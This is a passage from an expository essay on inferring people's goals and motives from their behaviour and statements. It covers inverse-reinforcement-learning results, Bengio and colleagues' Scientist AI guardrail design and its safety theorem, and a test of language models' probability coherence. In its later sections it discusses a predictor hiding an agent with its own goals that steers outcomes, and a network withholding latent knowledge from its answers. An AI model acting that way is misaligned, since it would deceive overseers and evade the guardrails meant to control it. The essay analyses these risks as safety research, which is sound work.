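Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward, written as a list of numbers, and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one. $D$ is the average divergence between the real and assumed policies in the states that the person visits, and $c$ measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Suppose the woman has no odd habit but always sets the thermostat half a degree too high. Then $c$ is 1 and $D$ is 0.125, so the squared error is at most 0.25 and the error is at most half a degree. The observer's error is exactly half a degree.

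They also show that the divergence caused by a small mistake about the discount factor has an upper bound, though the bound can be very loose. With the costs from the bus garage and a discount factor of 0.9 in place of 0.89, the bound is about 9, while the actual divergence is below 0.0001. The bound rises with the largest reward considered, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one about discount factors, which allowed arbitrarily large payments.

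Hong and colleagues tested their account on simulated biases and on ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-perfect policy to get models of the players that differed in accuracy. The closer the model was to the players' behaviour, the smaller the program's error in locating the pad. There was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred goal.

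Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and leave open how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two rewards, because two rewards with small numbers can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. These are good objections to a general guarantee, but they are weaker against the landing experiment, where the only unknown is a position and a small error means that the inferred position is close to the true one. The evidence suggests that inference can still work with a slightly wrong model of human error when the observer already knows what kind of goal to look for.

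### People who are still learning, and people who share money

Beginners make many mistakes that they later stop making. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer someone's reward by watching her learn a task. They assume either that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero or that her behaviour settles into a softmax policy. Under each assumption, they prove guarantees for some inference methods or show that no guarantee is possible.

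Both assumptions allow many kinds of early mistakes, but neither allows a systematic mistake to last. That is reasonable for someone learning to land a spacecraft, but it doesn't fit a man who means to save but gives in and goes shopping every payday for thirty years.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, assume softmax choice from the start. In their experiments, one player chooses between two ways of paying himself and a stranger, and another player tries to predict the choice. All four payoffs are random whole numbers from 1 to 5. In the usual version of the game, with a fixed sum to divide, a person who gives money away may want the recipient to have more or may dislike being ahead. Varying the payoffs helps distinguish these motives. If the chooser gets 2 either way and the stranger gets 3 or 5, someone who cares about the stranger's payoff picks 5, and someone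 who dislikes unequal payoffs picks 3.

Stanley and colleagues model the predictor as a Bayesian with a prior over the chooser's motives. The model described people's predictions better than both non-Bayesian alternatives and over 15,000 models that sort choosers into a few fixed types. To estimate the choosers' motives, the researchers compared 526 possible utility functions and selected one with seven parameters. Under that function, most choosers put some positive weight on a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own. They minded being ahead more than being behind, while the predictors initially expected the opposite.

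These figures describe motives only if mistakes are random. If a player saves effort by picking whichever option has the larger total, he will appear in the fitted model to care equally about both payoffs, because someone who did would make the same choices. Comparing more utility functions can't reveal the error, since one of them already fits him perfectly. The noise is also ambiguous. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that one number in their model represents both how random a predictor thinks the chooser is and how random the predictor's own answers are, because the games were too short to separate them.

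### When the designer already knows the goal

A designer who writes the simulated people also writes their goals, and so can check whether a program has found them. For Shah and colleagues' perfect demonstrator, the results included both the reward obtained and how often each program predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls of the grid had changed:

| Program | Moves predicted correctly | Reward obtained |
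|---|---|---|
| Learned planner with no near-perfect start | 72% | 3% |
| Learned planner with a near-perfect start | 64% | 88% |
| Exact calculation | 26% | 98% |

The program that was best at finding the goal was also the worst at predicting moves, and the best predictor was almost useless at finding the goal. Exact moves are hard to predict because several are often equally good. Someone who studied real people in the same way would have only the prediction scores in the middle column, and would probably choose the program in the top row.

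Simulations can show which methods fail even when their assumptions are true and which mistakes a method tolerates, but not whether people make those mistakes. The designer also gives every simulated demonstrator a definite reward that its errors prevent it from collecting, so simulations can't test whether people's desires and errors separate so clearly.

Experiments like the landing game come closer, because the players are real people and the researchers know where the pad is. Researchers could learn how people plan from many assigned tasks, then use that to infer the goals people choose for themselves. But this works only if people plan the same way in both settings. Shah and colleagues call even their version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The saver, for example, might manage an experimenter's money perfectly and still spend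 his own at the shops.

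## Scientist AI and the explanation of human statements

Most of what a machine can learn about people comes from things they have written. Writing is an action, and people have reasons for it. If an analyst writes that a bank is sound, the bank may be sound, she may be wrong, or its owners may have paid her to say so. A language model trained to continue text learns that people write such sentences, which is different from learning whether they are true.

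LawZero, the research organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, plans to build a system that explains such sentences instead of imitating them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it **Scientist AI**. It has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by the theories' posterior probabilities. The system is meant to have no goals of its own. One proposed use is as a **guardrail** that blocks another AI's proposed action if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a more formal design and argues that it would be safe. The paper sets out requirements for such a system and doesn't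 report that one has been built.

### Recording who said what

The design starts by converting every source into statements that are either true or false. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a **communication act**, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true even though the claim is false. Someone who writes "Hello!" makes no claim, but the record that they wrote it is still true.

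Bengio and colleagues convert "Red is the best color" into data in two ways. In one place they record that Bengio said this, and in another they record that he prefers red to other colours. The second version already includes an interpretation of what he wants, but he might have praised red to please a friend who had just painted her kitchen red. By their own rule, a source's words count as a communication act unless there is a measurement or a proof, so only the first version belongs in the data.

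A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the posterior probability of any statement, given any context. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might help to answer a question. The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are and what follows from them, and can average over several sets of them. Bengio and colleagues compare this to judging a mathematical conjecture with the help of a sketched proof.

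Whenever someone makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true, even in subjects where its data contain little but people's opinions. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central to the best explanations because one fact can account for many statements. For example, the fact that a chemical compound is poisonous would explain laboratory reports, newspaper stories and warning labels in several languages.

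### Facts, beliefs and motives

A fact usually affects what someone writes by affecting what she believes, and her motive determines what she does with the belief. A simple way to write this is

$$P(\text{she says } x) = \sum_{f,\,b,\,m} P(f)\,P(b \mid f)\,P(m)\,P(\text{she says } x \mid b, m)$$

where $f$ is whether $x$ is true, $b$ is whether she believes it and $m$ is her motive. The formula assumes that her motive doesn't depend on the fact or affect her belief, which wishful thinking would violate.

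The design requires the Explainer to consider $f$, but doesn't require it to consider $b$ or $m$. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his co-authors mention the writer's or speaker's intentions as another possible cause of a statement, and say that the system should discover such causes for itself. They class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can generally only infer their probability. How well the system explains a statement will therefore depend on whether the Explainer proposes the right motives.

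### Favourable reports on banks

Suppose the data contain one analyst's report on each of many banks, and 80 per cent of the reports call the bank sound. Perhaps the analysts are honest and always right, and 80 per cent of banks are sound. Or perhaps 60 per cent of the reports are promotional and always favourable, the other 40 per cent are honest and accurate, and only half of the banks are sound. The share of favourable reports is then

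$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

so the two explanations fit equally well. A system that treated the reports as facts would conclude that 80 per cent of banks are sound. Recording them as communication acts avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

If the Predictor starts with even odds between the explanations, reading more reports won't change those odds. A bank that gets a favourable report is certainly sound if the analysts are honest, and has a $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5 per cent, chance of being sound if many reports are promotional. The Predictor should therefore put the chance at the average of the two, about 81 per cent.

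Auditors can separate the explanations by checking a random sample of the banks:

| | All reports honest | 60% promotional |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that are favourable | 80% | 80% |
| Banks with favourable reports that prove sound | 100% | 62.5% |
| Unsound banks that had favourable reports | 0% | 60% |

If ten banks with favourable reports all pass their audits, the evidence favours honesty by about 110 to 1. If one fails, the honest explanation is wrong, or at least the analysts sometimes make mistakes. The audited banks have to be chosen at random. If auditors visited only banks customers had complained about, they would probably find fewer sound banks and overestimate how many reports were promotional.

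The audits also help to fix what "sound" means in the Predictor. Suppose the promotional reports are all about banks that paid for them. Then the 80 per cent of banks with favourable reports are exactly those that are sound or have paid. A latent variable labelled "the bank is sound" could stand for "the bank is sound or has paid" and predict every report perfectly, so the honest explanation is in effect the promotional one with "sound" redefined.

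Bengio and colleagues' answer to this kind of problem is what they call **semantic anchoring**. The same words appear in measurements, translations, contradictions and reports from other sources, so a variable with the wrong meaning should fit the whole body of evidence less well, or need a longer description. This is plausible for words that people often check against the world, but less reassuring where almost all the evidence consists of statements with the same bias. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption to test, for instance by comparing the Predictor's answers to whether something is true and whether someone would say so.

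### Why the promoters wrote as they did

Suppose the audits show that all the sound banks had favourable reports, and so did 60 per cent of the unsound ones. We still wouldn't know why anyone wrote the misleading reports. One author might know that a bank is failing and praise it for the fee. Another might want to warn her readers but give in to an editor who threatens to sack her. A third might sincerely believe in every bank she writes about because she relies on the bank's own accounts. The reports and audits would be the same whichever of these descriptions applied to all the misleading reports. The third author is reporting what she believes rather than promoting the banks, so the audits don't show that anybody lied.

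Other evidence could narrow the possibilities. If a government banned payments from banks and the fee-takers then became accurate, the share of favourable reports would fall to 50 per cent. If the authors were credulous instead, it would stay at 80 per cent. A private message in which an author admits that a bank is failing would count strongly against sincere belief. But the message is another communication act, and either the fee-taker or the frightened employee could have written it. The author may also tell an investigator that she hated the work, but either of them might say that after being caught.

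The questions one could ask about these reports therefore depend to different degrees on the choice of explanation:

| Question | Answer from the reports alone | Answer after the audits | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the next report be favourable? | 80% | 80% | Nothing, while conditions stay the same |
| Is a bank with a favourable report sound? | 62.5% or 100% | 62.5% | Nothing, for a typical bank |
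| Does the author of a misleading report want the fee? | Undetermined | Undetermined | Evidence about her motives, and assumptions about how they affect her writing |
| Would a job at a publication that takes no fees harm her? | Undetermined | Undetermined | The same, and a standard of harm |

The new job would deprive the fee-taker of money she wants, but it would free the frightened employee to write what she believes. Deciding which of these counts as harm also takes a normative assumption. Bengio and colleagues leave that kind of decision to the people designing a guardrail, who have to specify the harmful event it should prevent. Bengio and colleagues call choosing the right event a very difficult question and don't try to resolve it.

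They also consider the objection that their method requires a position on whether contested moral claims can be true or false. They reply that it only needs to record who made the claim, which everyone can agree on. But their guarantees of accuracy then cover only claims with a definite truth value. The claim that the frightened employee is making a mistake by her own standards may not have one.

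Some harms depend much less on what people want. A poisoned reservoir harms a town whatever its residents' ambitions are, so a guardrail can recognise the danger without deciding what they believe or want. The guardrail may still need to predict how people will behave in unfamiliar circumstances, such as what a customer would do with a dangerous chemical, and rival accounts of the customer's motives could lead to different predictions.

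### The prior, and explanations that tie

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adopts a simplicity prior, which favours theories with short descriptions. It calls the choice of language for stating theories an important question, and leaves open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough about that choice. Bengio and colleagues ask for a "broad and epistemically neutral" prior and give a preference for short descriptions as an example, but they don't specify a language either.

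Such a prior may be less neutral than it sounds. The promotional explanation of the bank reports must also specify the share of reports that are promotional. If that takes 10 more bits, the prior favours honesty by 1,024 to 1. The Predictor would then give any bank with a favourable report a more than 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, however many reports it had read. A single failed audit would correct this, but no audit could correct the prior if the 10 bits separated two motives for writing the same reports.

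Both papers recognise that several explanations can fit the data. The earlier paper considers two equally good explanations, one of which predicts that an action is harmful. Ordinary training can leave a network relying on either one arbitrarily, whereas Scientist AI should average their estimates of the risk. The later paper describes two causal models that can't be told apart. In one, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in the other the reverse is true. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes, but Bengio and colleagues don't discuss the more troublesome case in which different combinations of beliefs, desires and reasoning produce the same behaviour.

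Their technical assumptions are compatible with it, though. They assume that the data will eventually reveal as much about the true causal model as all observable variables together could. If two motives have the same observable effects, the data can satisfy this condition without changing the prior odds between them. For questions about such motives, the guarantee is that the Predictor approaches the correct posterior. If the posterior gives a probability of 2/3 that an analyst writes for money, a perfect Predictor will report 2/3 even if she doesn't care about money.

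### What the safety argument needs

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* stresses that each question must have exactly one correct probability. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden agent inside the system could choose between them to influence the world. This requires a unique posterior, but it doesn't require a unique explanation. The 81 per cent chance that a bank is sound is a single answer, even though it comes from two explanations. (Bayes' rule fails to give a single answer only when the question assumes something with zero probability.)

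Bengio and colleagues also require that training push the Predictor to match the posterior for a fixed set of data, and they forbid any reward for what happens after people see its answers. Roughly, their formal version of this condition, **consequence-invariance**, requires training to treat futures the same if they differ only by a relabelling that leaves the past and the prior unchanged.

In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and predicting "up" makes a move up more likely. A system whose goal was to bring the number to 10 could predict "up" whenever it was below 10 and "down" whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because any pull towards 10 has to come with an equal pull towards −10. They acknowledge that the Predictor could still pull the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

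Real training will never match the posterior exactly, so they also ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous Predictor along the way. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than some accepted amount, as judged by the exact posterior. The main theorem is

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R$$

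Possible Predictors are grouped by how badly they score in training. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short assuming $C$ is finite, so the argument depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues can't calculate either number, but they argue that $C$ should be small because no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, and that $R$ should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 people's mental health only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes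 were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the calculation is only an illustration. But one wrong idea can cause thousands of mistakes. A Predictor that has never considered that a report might be promotional will overestimate the soundness of every bank that gets a favourable one, without any intention to deceive. The theorem counts such a Predictor as dangerous if enough harm would follow, but the argument from coordination gives little reason to think that such Predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues set aside harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes in that argument, but these honest mistakes would all point in the same direction.

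The argument doesn't require the system to find the one true account of anyone's mind, but it does require the honest posterior to be good enough to act on. Bengio and colleagues state this as a separate assumption, that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the added risk within the accepted amount. They say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior would identify the relevant dangers.

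The bank reports illustrate this assumption. Suppose an AI agent proposes to move a pension fund's savings into a bank with a favourable report, and the harmful event is the fund's collapse. The chance of a collapse is 1 per cent without the move. The move leaves it at 1 per cent if the reports are honest, but raises it to 37.5 per cent if many are promotional. The guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of harm by at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, it blocks the move if the overall chance of a collapse is at least about 2.7 per cent, which means the promotional explanation has a probability of at least 4.6 per cent.

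If the explanations are equally likely, the guardrail blocks the move by a wide margin without having to determine which one is true. But if the prior favours honesty by 1,024 to 1 and no audits have taken place, a guardrail using a correctly calculated posterior approves the move. Averaging over the explanations protects the fund only if the one that predicts harm has enough weight.

The same condition limits Bengio and colleagues' reply to an objection from Paul Christiano. In 2016, Christiano suggested that a posterior might include theories that explain the data but also contain an agent with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a posterior would also predict the harm the agent does, making the guardrail more cautious. They add that people could find the agent by asking the system to explain its data. This is a good answer when the malicious explanation has substantial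 weight and the system can find it.

### When inference misses an explanation

No computer can examine every theory that might explain a large body of data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for good theories to a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The altimeter gives the height of the ground underfoot but can't show that there is a higher peak somewhere else. Similarly, training can compare the theories the network tries, but a good theory it never tries may get almost no probability.

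Suppose the promotional explanation has a posterior probability of 5 per cent, just enough for the guardrail to block the pension fund's move. If the system bases its estimate on ten explanations drawn in proportion to their posterior probabilities, there is a 60 per cent chance that none will be promotional. With 100 draws, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. More draws don't help if the Explainer never generates the promotional explanation.

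The omission wouldn't show in the system's predictions of what analysts write. With only the honest explanation, it would still correctly expect 80 per cent of reports to be favourable. A failed audit would reveal that something was missing. But if the system had instead missed one of the analyst's possible motives, the audits would come out as it expected.

The Scientist AI paper suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories so that it at least considers them, but accepts that it may still miss better ones. This could work well for promotional reports, because promotion is a familiar explanation that people have written about. It would help less with an unusual person's private reasons. The paper also proposes measuring how uncertain the network's estimates are and setting cautious thresholds, but these are meant for errors in the details of theories that the network has roughly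 found. They are less able to guard against a missing explanation, because it can make the system too confident.

Limited computing power also favours theories that are easy to use. The Scientist AI paper gives the example of a large molecule, where the system would rely on chemistry because calculating the molecule's behaviour from quantum physics would take too long. It predicts that the same pressure will work against theories that contain unnecessary hidden agendas. The pressure may also work against complicated accounts of human motives. Predicting an analyst who weighs her fee against her reputation takes more computation than predicting one who writes what she sees. If both accounts fit the reports, the system may favour the simpler analyst partly because she takes less computation to simulate. This preference would act as a second prior that nobody had chosen.

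In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. A system may contain information that its answers don't reveal. For example, a network might internally detect the pattern of promotional reports but still answer questions about a bank as a typical analyst would. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to state its latent explanations in ordinary language. The probabilities it assigns to these explanations affect its answer, and training penalises it when those probabilities are inconsistent. An explanation that only sounded good would therefore tend to worsen its score.

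They admit that this solves only part of the problem, because the network could hold beliefs that it can't put into words. They think the safety argument doesn't need a complete solution, since hidden knowledge would be dangerous only if it led to many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. They also respond to critics who point out that exact Bayesian inference is impossible in practice. A cautious system, they say, can decline to answer when it is very uncertain, and approximation errors don't give it a reason to steer the world. This is a fair reply to the worry that the system will acquire goals, but it doesn't address the case where the system is confident because it has missed an explanation.

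### Whether language models' probabilities fit together

Scientist AI can answer a question directly or by averaging over latent explanations. If its probabilities are consistent, both methods give the same result:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether current language models already satisfy this equation without special training. In one question, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model sees how often some of the sources have been right before, and has to judge whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is

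$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to match another. Other questions were about faulty machines, the effects of battery-charging methods, and claims made up of several linked parts. Some questions gave every number needed for the calculation, and others used only words such as "usually".

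Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the average in log-odds. Near a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A model that answered 0.35 about the textile plant and got everything else right would have a gap of about 0.2. He also worded some questions three ways, to separate unstable answers from inconsistencies that persist across wordings.

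| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
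| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap because it comes from a subset of the questions and gives extra weight to large inconsistencies.)

The two most consistent models were within 2 percentage points on average. The persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on 83 comparisons from 57 questions. Models that reasoned longer were no more consistent, and a given model was no more consistent when a question's wording led it to reason longer.

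All the models did well on calculations with every number supplied, except on questions about claims with several parts. The gaps were largest when those questions described the evidence only in words, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

The persistent gaps varied from question to question, so neither asking again nor applying a fixed correction would remove them. Potash concludes that a system that combined these models' judgements the way Scientist AI combines its own would inherit the inconsistencies. Scientist AI's training is meant to reduce them, so the test doesn't settle whether the full design would have the same problem. It is more relevant to the short-term plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which is to fine-tune an existing model into a guardrail.

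For every model, answers with a larger gap between the direct answer and the average tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. But the gap doesn't show which of the two to trust. When it was large, the average was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time for Gemini and 28 per cent for Haiku. Over all the questions, the average beat the direct answer less than half the time for every model.

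A small gap is weaker evidence that an answer is right. A Predictor that assigned probability 0 to promotional reports would assign probability 1 to the soundness of every bank with a favourable report. Averaging would give the same answer, because $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.625 = 1$, so the Predictor would pass this test perfectly. Potash's questions also specify which hidden possibilities to consider, so they don't test whether the model would consider them unprompted.
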